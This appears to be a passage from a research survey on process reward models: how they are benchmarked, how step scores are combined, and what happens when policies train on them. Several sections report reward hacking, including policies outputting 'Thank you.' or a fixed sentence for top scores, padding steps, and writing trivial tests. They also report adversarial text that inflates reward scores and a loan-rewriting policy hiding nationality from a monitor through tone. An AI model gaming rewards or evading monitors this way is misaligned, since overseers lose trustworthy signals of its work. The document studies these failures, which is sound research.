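Skywork's average is misleading because Skywork found four of the seven errors in the GSM8K part, and those seven cases make up a quarter of the average. The gap between the PRMs trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels and on PRM800K is large with or without that part. But the PRM that found about ten times as many errors picked the right answer only 0.6 percentage points more often.

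The tests sometimes agree. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which the team trained on labels that rollouts and a judge agreed on, leads the table in every column. But a model can score well on best-of-N without judging steps well. The team's 72-billion-parameter ORM, which scores whole solutions, picked right answers 68.9% of the time, almost as often as their PRM of the same size (69.3%). On ProcessBench, where the team gave the ORM one prefix at a time, its F1 was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

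Solutions with right answers but wrong steps also matter more in some fields than in others. In their engineering study, Gull and colleagues found that experts' judgements of whether the reasoning was sound almost always matched whether the answer was right. A PRM that picks right answers to such problems will therefore usually pick sound solutions too, but on olympiad mathematics it often won't.

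### Combining the step scores

Best-of-N needs one score per solution, and a PRM produces one per step. The usual rules are to multiply the step scores, to take the lowest, or to take the last. Some researchers use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. The choice can change which solution wins:

| Hypothetical solution | Product | Geometric mean | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
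| Five steps at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps at 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ten steps, the fourth at 0.30 and the rest at 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what a score means. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, given that the earlier steps are, then the product is the probability that the whole solution is valid. In a PRM trained on rollout labels, each score is instead a value, the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Multiplying values makes no sense because the last one already takes the whole solution into account. If the solver has a 60% chance of success after each of three steps, the chance that the solution ends in the right answer is still 60%, but the product is 0.6³, or 22%.

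Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product of the step scores and the lowest step score worked better for those trained on labels from judges or humans. Their main best-of-8 comparison used the product for every PRM, so it probably understates how well the rollout-trained PRMs pick answers.

The argument for using the lowest step score is that a proof is only as good as its weakest step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* uses it for this reason, although the plain average did slightly better in its experiments. The highest score did badly, as one would expect, since one excellent step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere. But the lowest score ignores how many doubtful steps there are, so a solution whose lowest step score is 0.5 gets the same result whether one step scored that low or ten did.

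The product of the step scores tends to be higher for short solutions, as in the top two rows of the table. This is reasonable if every step has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, because a longer solution is then more likely to contain an error. But some PRMs may rarely give more than 0.95 even to obvious steps, and a policy may spread the same argument over twice as many lines, in which case the product penalises a solution for its layout.

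*CoLD* (2025) describes another length effect, in which PRMs give longer steps higher scores even when the reasoning is no better. A solution written in a few long steps could therefore get a higher overall score, both because each step scores higher and because fewer scores are multiplied together.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how much the rule for combining step scores matters with everything else held constant. For each problem, he took 32 finished solutions, deleted one step from one of them to leave a gap in the argument, had the PRM score the shortened copy, and checked whether adding it to the candidates changed which solution was chosen. The choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two test sets, by 9.6 percentage points on average. Eleven of the 14 differences were statistically significant.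 Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so the product tends to rise when a solution skips a step.

For the small Qwen PRM, the effect was slight, and accuracy on the original solutions barely differed. Of 500 MATH problems, the product picked a right answer for 372 and the geometric mean for 369. But the two rules picked different solutions to 216 of these problems, and in 149 of those cases both solutions had the right answer. If users will read the reasoning, it matters which rule chose better in those 149 cases, but best-of-N doesn't measure this.

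Developers who only need the final answer can combine the PRM's scores with voting. In *SCAN* (2025), a weighted vote like the one Uesato and colleagues used worked better than picking the solution with the highest minimum step score. Voting makes best-of-N even less informative about the PRM, because much of the accuracy comes from how often the policy's sampled solutions reach the same answer.

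### PRMBench: errors added on purpose

ProcessBench uses mistakes that models made naturally. *PRMBench* instead uses correct solutions from PRM800K that GPT-4o rewrote to contain particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a circular argument. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

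PRMBench also grades every step instead of stopping at the first error. According to Zheng, Wang and colleagues, who use the same measure for their medical test, the score is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. Unlike the F1 in ProcessBench, each is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of steps the PRM marks as wrong that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that it marks as wrong. The same definitions apply to correct steps. Random guessing scores 50.

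In the original study, two models tied for the best model score, 68.8: o1-mini, which the researchers tested on only 394 items, and an early reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0. People scored 83.8. The best PRM, the larger Qwen model, scored 68.2. Some PRMs did badly because they approved nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones.

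PRMs had particular trouble with redundant steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 78.5 on false claims stated with confidence but 49.0 on redundancy, slightly worse than guessing. But redundant steps are valid, and the Qwen team had trained this PRM to approve valid steps, so the low score partly reflects a different definition of a good step from PRMBench's. People scored 80.2 on redundancy, so they could apply PRMBench's definition.

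PRMBench gives further evidence that best-of-N selection and step judgement are separate skills. In one test, seven PRMs chose among eight solutions by the reasoning model QwQ. The rank correlation between their accuracy at choosing and their PRMBench scores was −0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. MathShepherd-7B had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven (47.0) but picked right answers more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% against 73.4%). Seven PRMs are too few to rule out a modest correlation, and their accuracies were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 6.4 for the PRMBench scores.

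Newer results for small PRMs are only slightly higher. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 67.2 after further training on 12,000 pairs. These results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. On the medical test, Zheng, Wang and colleagues got 75.4 from GPT-5.4 with a prompt and 56.1 from a released medical PRM, which caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but also rejected many correct ones. The medical test differs from the original study in subject and errors, so the 75.4 can't be compared directly with the original 68.8.

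Overlap with training data can also inflate a score. PRMBench contains solutions from PRM800K, a dataset used to train many PRMs, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes those models from its PRMBench comparison.

### EngTrace and the problem of rare errors

Gull and colleagues tested three open PRMs on the 300 engineering solutions in EngTrace that experts had labelled step by step. The best one ranked steps well, with an AUROC of 0.825. This means it scores a random sound step higher than a random wrong one 82.5% of the time.

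Its scores for single steps were much less useful. Gull and colleagues counted a step as flagged if it scored below 0.5. Across all solutions, 54% of the flagged steps were wrong. In solutions with a correct final answer, only 25% were.

These results are compatible because wrong steps are rare in solutions that reach the right answer. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

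where b is the share of steps that are wrong (the base rate), c is the share of wrong steps that the PRM flags, and f is the share of sound steps that it flags. Suppose a PRM flags 60% of wrong steps and 7.5% of sound ones. The table applies these made-up rates to 1,000 steps from each kind of solution:

| Solutions | Wrong steps | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
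| Wrong final answer | 200 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Right final answer | 40 | 24 | 72 | 25% |

The PRM judges steps equally well in both rows. Its precision falls because there are fewer errors to find and more sound steps to flag by mistake. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't reflect this drop.

A stricter cut-off would normally reduce the false alarms but miss more errors. Gull and colleagues tried stricter cut-offs, but none raised precision to 80% in solutions with right answers. The base rate may not be the only cause. Of the 178 wrong steps the experts found in these solutions, 175 were calculation slips, which may be harder for a PRM to detect than errors that make the final answer wrong. A program that recomputed the displayed arithmetic did much better. About 82% of its flags were correct, and it found 43% of the wrong steps.

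A PRM with 25% precision could still help a developer choose among many solutions, where ranking matters more than any single verdict. But an engineer who checked every step it flagged in solutions with correct final answers would find no error in about three out of four. Precision can also fall as models improve, because a better policy makes fewer errors, while the PRM's false alarms on sound steps may stay as common.

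### The labels behind the tests

Researchers decide whether a PRM has missed an error or raised a false alarm by comparing its verdict with a reference label, which is itself somebody's judgement. ProcessBench uses experts' verdicts. PRMBench starts from solutions that PRM800K's labellers approved and adds errors that GPT-4o wrote, and its researchers checked only a sample of these. In EngTrace, a program computes the correct intermediate quantities, but people decided which steps were wrong, and they didn't always agree. Best-of-N avoids relying on such labels only because it doesn't test step judgements.

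ProcessBench's rule that three annotators must agree removes many careless labels. It also removes the solutions that experts find hardest to judge, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a high F1 is weak evidence of how well a model judges contested steps. The rule also can't catch an error that all three annotators overlook. When annotators found no mistake in a solution with a wrong answer, the researchers knew something was wrong and discarded it. They had no such check for solutions with right answers, which include every solution that ProcessBench labels sound.

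Suppose four in every hundred solutions labelled sound contain an error that every annotator missed. A PRM that flags only those four scores 96% on these solutions, while a PRM that misses the same errors as the annotators scores 100%. When two strong PRMs are only a few points apart, the one with the lower score could therefore be better.

Planted errors, which Gull and colleagues also used to test their experts, are a partial way around this. To test model judges, the researchers altered a rule or formula in each of 60 error-free solutions without changing any of the numbers. One solution gave the hydraulic radius of a channel as its cross-sectional area divided by its wetted perimeter, R = A/P. They changed the formula to R = P/A and left the calculation, 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m, as it was. GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 caught the error, but a third model judge didn't. The best of the four judges caught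 22 of the 60 errors. The researchers knew the altered steps were wrong without relying on anyone's opinion, but they still had to establish that the original solutions were error-free.

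## What happens when a model is trained against step scores

A PRM can choose well among finished solutions and still ruin a policy that trains on its scores. Suppose it gives top scores to a type of worthless text that the policy writes once in every 10,000 solutions. In best-of-8, this text will appear among the candidates for fewer than one problem in a thousand. But a modest reinforcement learning run samples about 250,000 solutions, so the text will turn up around 25 times, and each time the optimiser makes it more likely, until it is no longer rare. This doesn't require the policy to understand the PRM, because training raises the probability of anything that scores well.

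Training also changes the solutions the PRM has to judge. The PRM learned from solutions by other models or by earlier versions of the policy, and that training data becomes less relevant as the policy's solutions grow less like it.

### Paying by the step

Reinforcement learning turns the step scores into credit for each step. The standard method gives a step the sum of its own score and all later scores. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution gets a total of 9 and a four-step solution gets 3.6, even if both make the same argument. The policy can therefore increase its reward by adding steps that restate the problem or describe what it will do next.

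Cheng and his co-workers found a worse version of this problem, which they describe in a paper on how to assign credit (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*). Their PRM gave wrong steps negative scores. Their remedy is to credit a solution with its lowest step score instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst one's score, and later steps get nothing. The scores in this table are made up:

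| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Lists the known facts | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Announces a plan | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Starts calculating, correctly | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Makes a mistake | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Builds on the mistake | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the preamble and penalises the calculation, including its correct first step. In the real runs, the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Taking the minimum discourages the whole attempt, much as a wrong final answer would. It also removes the reward for padding, since ten steps at 0.9 and four steps at 0.9 both earn 0.9.

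In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that grows steeply as the score falls. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their setting puts 99.5% of the weight on the lowest score. The rest of the training code stays the same.

The PRM was trained on PRM800K and then used to train three Qwen policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed credit, training collapsed after 25 updates. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five test sets fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by update 80. With minimum credit, its average accuracy rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% of a policy rewarded only for right answers. The runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many updates to match the answer-only policy on one of the test sets.

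The best result, 53.3%, came from combining the PRM with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The combined policy led the answer-only policy by five points, but the lead shrinks to 0.6 points without one test of 40 problems, where the combined policy solved 33 and the answer-only policy solved 24. The combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with the other two base policies, where no single test accounted for as much of the lead.

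These figures come from the best saved version of each policy, which matters because training on the PRM alone broke down later. Around update 270, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. They attribute it to the PRM scoring each step without information about whether another follows, so it can't penalise a solution for stopping.

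Using the minimum step score as the reward probably contributes to this too. A ten-step solution has ten chances to receive a low score and "Thank you." has only one, so the policy has an incentive to leave steps out. Summing the scores creates the opposite incentive. Checking some of the answers helps because "Thank you." never matches the reference answer.

Answer checks can also accept bad solutions. In a run that doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the policy started to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer-checking program marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM could in principle have given the repetition low scores, but its training data contained nothing like it.

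### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. Its paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), became the best-known case against them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, lists the reasons the paper gave:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a fine-grained step.
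2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it makes the whole process more complicated and expensive.

DeepSeek rewarded right answers and correct formatting instead. It sampled 512 solutions per update for 10,400 updates, more than five million in all, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to reason without a PRM, but it doesn't show how much a good PRM would have added.

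The first two premises are specific to steps, but the third applies to any learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* rejects both outcome and process reward models for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Steps are hard to define, since the usual division at line breaks depends on formatting. Training makes this worse, because the policy controls where the line breaks go. In one variant of their method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other solutions from every step. This penalised solutions with many steps, and the policy came to write each solution as one very long step. Defining a step is much less of a problem on agent tasks, because each action is already a separate step.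 For example, scoring single actions with the commercial decision model clearly improved the household agent.

Judging whether a step is correct has become easier since January 2025, at least on school mathematics, where a prompted model can now find the first error in most flawed solutions. *VeriGate* found, however, that a PRM's scores separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH problems but much less well on olympiad problems and on the difficult DAPO-MATH training set, where many right solutions scored low. Good step scores would help most on hard problems, because a policy that rarely reaches the right answer gets little guidance from answer checks.

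### A task where every step reward failed

Even clear steps with known answers may not be enough. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) uses price puzzles in which each sentence is an equation relating the prices of two restaurant dishes. The policy has to work through a chain of 5 to 14 equations to find the price in the question. In half of the puzzles, one equation is missing and the right answer is "Unknown". A second dataset asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules.

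The researchers tried many step rewards on three Qwen policies with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They split the reasoning into steps by sentence, line break or explicit tag. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, or combined the two rewards with different weights. The scores came from a model judge, from rules that matched intermediate values, or from measures of the policy's own uncertainty. None of these rewards gave any of the policies a useful training signal on either dataset.

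DeepSeek's first two premises don't explain this failure well, at least for the price puzzles. The instructions asked for one dish's price per step, and a program can compare that price with the true one. A likelier explanation is that the policies almost never found a complete derivation. Ordinary GRPO with answer checks also failed on the price puzzles. All three policies learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is correct for half the puzzles. A method that added a correct solution to every group of samples did better, reaching 99.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, though only 66% and 61% with the other two. Step scores can only favour some of the policy's own attempts over others, which doesn't help much if all of them fail.

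Liu and colleagues describe the step rewards in a short appendix without results for each attempt, so it's hard to tell whether any came close. They also found that plausible rewards for the two datasets differed substantially. This supports the objection that good step rewards may need a lot of design work for every new kind of task, which is a more modest objection than DeepSeek's.

### High scores without right answers

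The evidence for reward hacking is stronger. In March 2026, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two PRMs from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They began by changing existing solutions or their questions and measuring how the scores moved. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows average changes for the two larger PRMs:

| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
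|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded, same meaning | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs' scores stayed about the same after the rewording, as they should, but did not reliably fall after the serious changes. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched the question. But a PRM whose score barely changes when the question is missing can't be checking whether the solution answers it.

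They then searched for text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions to AIME problems. On solutions they hadn't used in the search, the small Skywork PRM's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. The search used eight solutions and this check used another eight, so the smaller differences mean little, but the small Skywork PRM was clearly vulnerable.

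Finally, they trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2024 AIME problems using only a PRM's scores as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy stayed at or below 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

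That sentence contains no errors, so a PRM that checks for errors would not mark it down. The researchers used the lowest step score for this PRM, so the safest output for the policy was a single harmless step, like "Thank you." in the earlier experiment. The Qwen PRM had also been the most resistant to the optimised text, so a developer who relied on that test would have picked the PRM that failed most completely in training.

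The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To see how much of its gain was style, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, since the policy still got almost every answer wrong.

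AIME problems are far too hard for this policy. In the *VeriGate* experiments, the same model solved none of them after ordinary training on right answers. With almost no correct solutions to reinforce, even a good PRM might not have raised accuracy. The result therefore shows that a policy can push PRM scores almost to the maximum while learning nothing useful, but not how often this would happen on problems the policy can sometimes solve. Cheng and colleagues' runs are more informative about that, because their policy improved for a while before it started to hack the reward.

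### Letting the PRM choose the examples

If optimising a PRM's scores is dangerous, a developer can instead use them only to choose which solutions the policy trains on. PROF, the method introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), does this and bases the reward on the answer check alone.

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, five right and three wrong, and the developer wants to train on four. PROF keeps two of each to balance the groups. It keeps the two right solutions with the highest average step scores, and picks the two wrong ones at random or, in a second variant, by their low step scores. GRPO then gives the right solutions a weight of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so a wrong solution can't get a positive weight however good its steps look. PROF also lowers the ranking of solutions with only one step or too many, to stop the policy from exploiting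 the way solutions are divided into steps.

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with answer checks alone and with a common alternative that adds the average step score to the answer reward. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics test sets, using the better PROF variant for each policy:

| Policy | Answers only | Step scores added | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
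| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

Adding the step scores was worse than not using them. The policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions because an average also rewards padding. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.7, and six empty steps that each score 0.95 raise it to 0.87.

PROF's gains are modest, and picking the better variant for each policy slightly overstates them. On LLaMA, the other variant scored 22.7%, lower than training on answers alone. PROF also has to generate solutions that it then discards, but Ye and colleagues report that it stayed ahead when both methods used the same amount of compute. It doesn't seem to need a strong PRM, since the 7-billion-parameter policy still reached 51.0% with a much smaller one from Skywork.

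PROF's filter removed more flawed reasoning than random selection would have, but it left many flawed solutions in place. Before training, a Claude model found reasoning flaws in 26.3% of the 7-billion-parameter policy's solutions that reached the right answer. When PROF dropped the half of these solutions with the lowest step scores, it removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that dropping half at random would have removed. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

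Claude found flaws in 8% of right answers from the trained answer-only policy and 6% from the trained PROF policy. These figures come from different problems than the 26%, so the comparison is rough, but most of the improvement seems to have come from training on right answers rather than from the PRM.

### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* limits the PRM in a different way. GRPO learns from differences between solutions to the same problem, so if all eight solutions are wrong, each gets a weight of zero. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.95^8, or 66%. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of DAPO-MATH problems.

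VeriGate uses the PRM only for these problems. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, training is exactly the same as in ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, each step gets the sum of its own score and the later ones, minus the average of these sums across the group, divided by their standard deviation. The table shows accuracy averaged over six test sets for the small policy:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
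|---|---|
| Answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answers only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no answers | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the restriction | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The restriction matters far more than the way VeriGate combines the scores. It raises the simple product's result from 10.0% to 26.7%, close to VeriGate's. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative improvements. In absolute terms, VeriGate gained 3.0 points over GRPO and only 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. About two of the three points came from one set of contest problems, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points.

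The paper also proves that adding a constant to all the summed scores for a problem, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the training signal unchanged. The policy therefore gains nothing by inflating all the sums equally, but this doesn't rule out padding. Suppose two wrong solutions have four and ten steps, all scored 0.9. The sums average 4.18. The short solution's highest sum, at its first step, is only 3.6, so all its steps fall below the average, while the first six steps of the long one are above it. Training would therefore favour the longer solution's opening. The restriction keeps the damage small, because the PRM has no influence on a problem if any of the eight solutions is right.

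*VeriGate* checked for reward hacking by having a second PRM, trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, score solutions to problems the policy had failed completely:

| Trained on | Qwen PRM (used in training) | Second PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The policy trained on the product scored well only with the PRM used in its training, a clear sign of reward hacking. VeriGate's policy scored higher with the outside PRM but solved no more of these problems, so the higher score is weak evidence of better reasoning.

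### Grading whole proofs

Proofs have no final answer to check, so filters like PROF and VeriGate don't work for them. Ten months after the R1 paper, DeepSeek itself used a learned reward model for proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of defining steps by grading each proof as a whole. Its verifier lists any problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

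Mathematicians scored a first set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. This left a loophole: the verifier could get full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if it invented the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a second judge, again on experts' ratings, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. With this judge's verdict in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed equally accurate. (The second judge also measured the quality, so the improvement may be partly an artefact.)

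The policy then trained on the verifier's scores. It had to write a proof and assess it, and its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of the self-assessment)

When a proof deserves a score of 0, the policy receives a reward of 0.24 if it scores the proof 0 and explains why well, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate, well-explained assessment receives 1. The reward for accurate self-assessment was added because the policy tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

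DeepSeek's earlier objection to the resources retraining takes still applied, because the verifier needed retraining as the policy's proofs improved. Shao and colleagues automated most of the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof several times, and the second judge checks the flaws it reports. A proof gets a low label if enough flaws are confirmed and a 1 if none are. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human labelling.

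Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stalls or declines. That doesn't seem to have happened here. Experts graded the policy's best proofs and found that it had fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions. A policy that had only learned to fool the verifier would have failed their grading. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, the trained policy scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. It used a lot of computing time, with at least 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 checks of each.

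This result refutes the claim that training on a learned judge of reasoning must end in reward hacking. It is weaker evidence about step scores, because the judge graded whole proofs. Grading the whole proof removes the incentive to add harmless steps, and since the proof must be complete, "let's solve this problem step by step" would score 0 on its own. But a single score for a long proof doesn't show which parts earned it, which is the problem PRMs were meant to solve.

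### When step scores have helped

Most of the successful experiments kept some outside check on the PRM. In PROF and VeriGate, the answer check can override the PRM, and Cheng and colleagues needed answers to only a tenth of their problems to keep training stable. But answer checks during training aren't strictly necessary, since conditional reward modelling beat answer-only training without them. Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule also matched answer-only training before breaking down. "Inevitably" may therefore apply only to long runs on a fixed PRM. A developer who stops in time can keep the gains, although knowing when to stop requires some known answers or an independent judge.

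The outcome also depends on what the score measures. A PRM that only checks for errors gives full marks to a sentence that adds nothing to the solution. Setlur and colleagues' progress scores, which produced some of the best training results, give that sentence no credit because it doesn't change the chance of success.

The policy must also be able to solve some of the problems. Step scores add little on problems it nearly always solves. On problems far beyond its ability, as in *Reward Under Attack*, it can raise its score much more easily by changing its style than by finding a solution. On problems between these extremes, step scores can speed up learning considerably, as in the runs that needed 30% as many updates.

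Most of this evidence comes from policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer, on mathematics problems with short answers. A program can check those answers with almost no compute, so a gain of one to five points may not justify running a PRM on every solution. PRMs are easier to justify for agents, because their runs are long and their actions are easy to separate. But step scores can reward the wrong behavior there too, as they did for the shopping agent that learned to search instead of buying.

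## Whether approved steps make a model safer

Even where step scores add little accuracy, they might be worth using if they made models safer. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that they would in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the research organisation Ought. Outcome-based systems learn from final results, while in process-based systems people break a task into parts they understand and judge the reasoning steps directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun call supervising the process "safety by construction" and compare it to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. They fear that a sufficiently capable system trained on results will find it easier to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions than to do good work.

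Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who ran the two early annotation studies, make the same argument. The DeepMind team adds that a model judged on each step gains nothing from tampering with later feedback, and that people will be able to follow its reasoning because they approve only steps they understand. The OpenAI team calls the method "inherently safer" and reports that it also improved performance in mathematics.

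### Removing the reward for tampering

An assistant trained on its users' total satisfaction may learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, the assistant can still influence its users, but their later satisfaction adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The alternative is to penalise tampering. As Uesato and colleagues point out, this works only for tampering that someone can detect, and it is hard to tell whether a system has changed what people want.

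Scoring each step isn't enough to get this benefit, because standard reinforcement learning also credits a step with the scores of later steps. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write tests for a programming problem and then write code, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. A model judge scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Under standard reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass.

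MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) used the same scores but credited each step only with its own score, so easy tests no longer earned extra reward. The policy's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA prevented the trick without anyone having to notice it. The setting was artificial, since the researchers had prompted the policy to be a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

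Uesato and colleagues met this condition when they trained a policy with their PRM. They sampled 96 candidates for each step from the policy, used the PRM to pick one, and continued from there, treating each step as a separate episode. Methods that add up the scores of later steps don't meet the condition.

An action can also corrupt its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case. Suppose a useful action deserves a score of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 5 to the next score. An agent scored on the action it has just taken gets 5 for pressing the button and 1 for the useful action, even if training ignores everything that happens later.

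Their solution is to draw two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one and receives a score for the other:

average score of an action = true approval + average effect of tampering

If the agent presses the button 20% of the time, tampering adds 1 point on average to every score. The useful action then averages 2 and pressing the button averages 1, so training favours the useful action. The proof assumes that tampering raises all scores equally. The method would fail against an agent that could raise only the scores of bad actions.

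### Labels that depend on the result

The safety argument also requires the judge to ignore what a step led to. Farquhar and colleagues note that this rules out several automatic ways of labelling steps, and they tested one of them, which uses rollouts.

In this experiment, the policy rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher, it wrote favourably of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed the teacher's nationality to English and kept the finances the same, it cautioned that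 there was very little disposable income.

MONA prevented the hidden signals as long as a model judge scored the rewritten text. The researchers then had a frozen model make the loan decision from the rewritten text and used the result as the text's score. The hidden signals came back, even though training still credited each step only with its own score, because the policy had learned to influence the frozen model.

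*Math-Shepherd*'s labels come from rollouts in much the same way, and so do the progress scores that produced some of the best training results. Other sources of labels also let the result in, though often less directly:

| Source of step labels | How the result can affect the label |
|---|---|
| Rollouts, progress scores | Final answers determine the label |
| Implicit rewards | Final answers usually determine which solutions count as good |
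| DeepMind's annotators | They saw a correct solution, and the PRM trained on their labels started as a copy of an ORM |
| PRM800K's labellers | They knew the right answer and mostly read solutions that missed it |
| Model judges that read whole solutions | They can see how the solution ends |
| Formal checkers | Not at all, once a translation exists |

Human labels can still depend on results because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a person may judge a step directly or defer to how things turned out. For example, a manager who approves a misleading sales email because it doubled orders is supervising an outcome. Stuhlmüller and Byun want supervisors to use AI tools to help them evaluate actions thoroughly before anyone knows the result.

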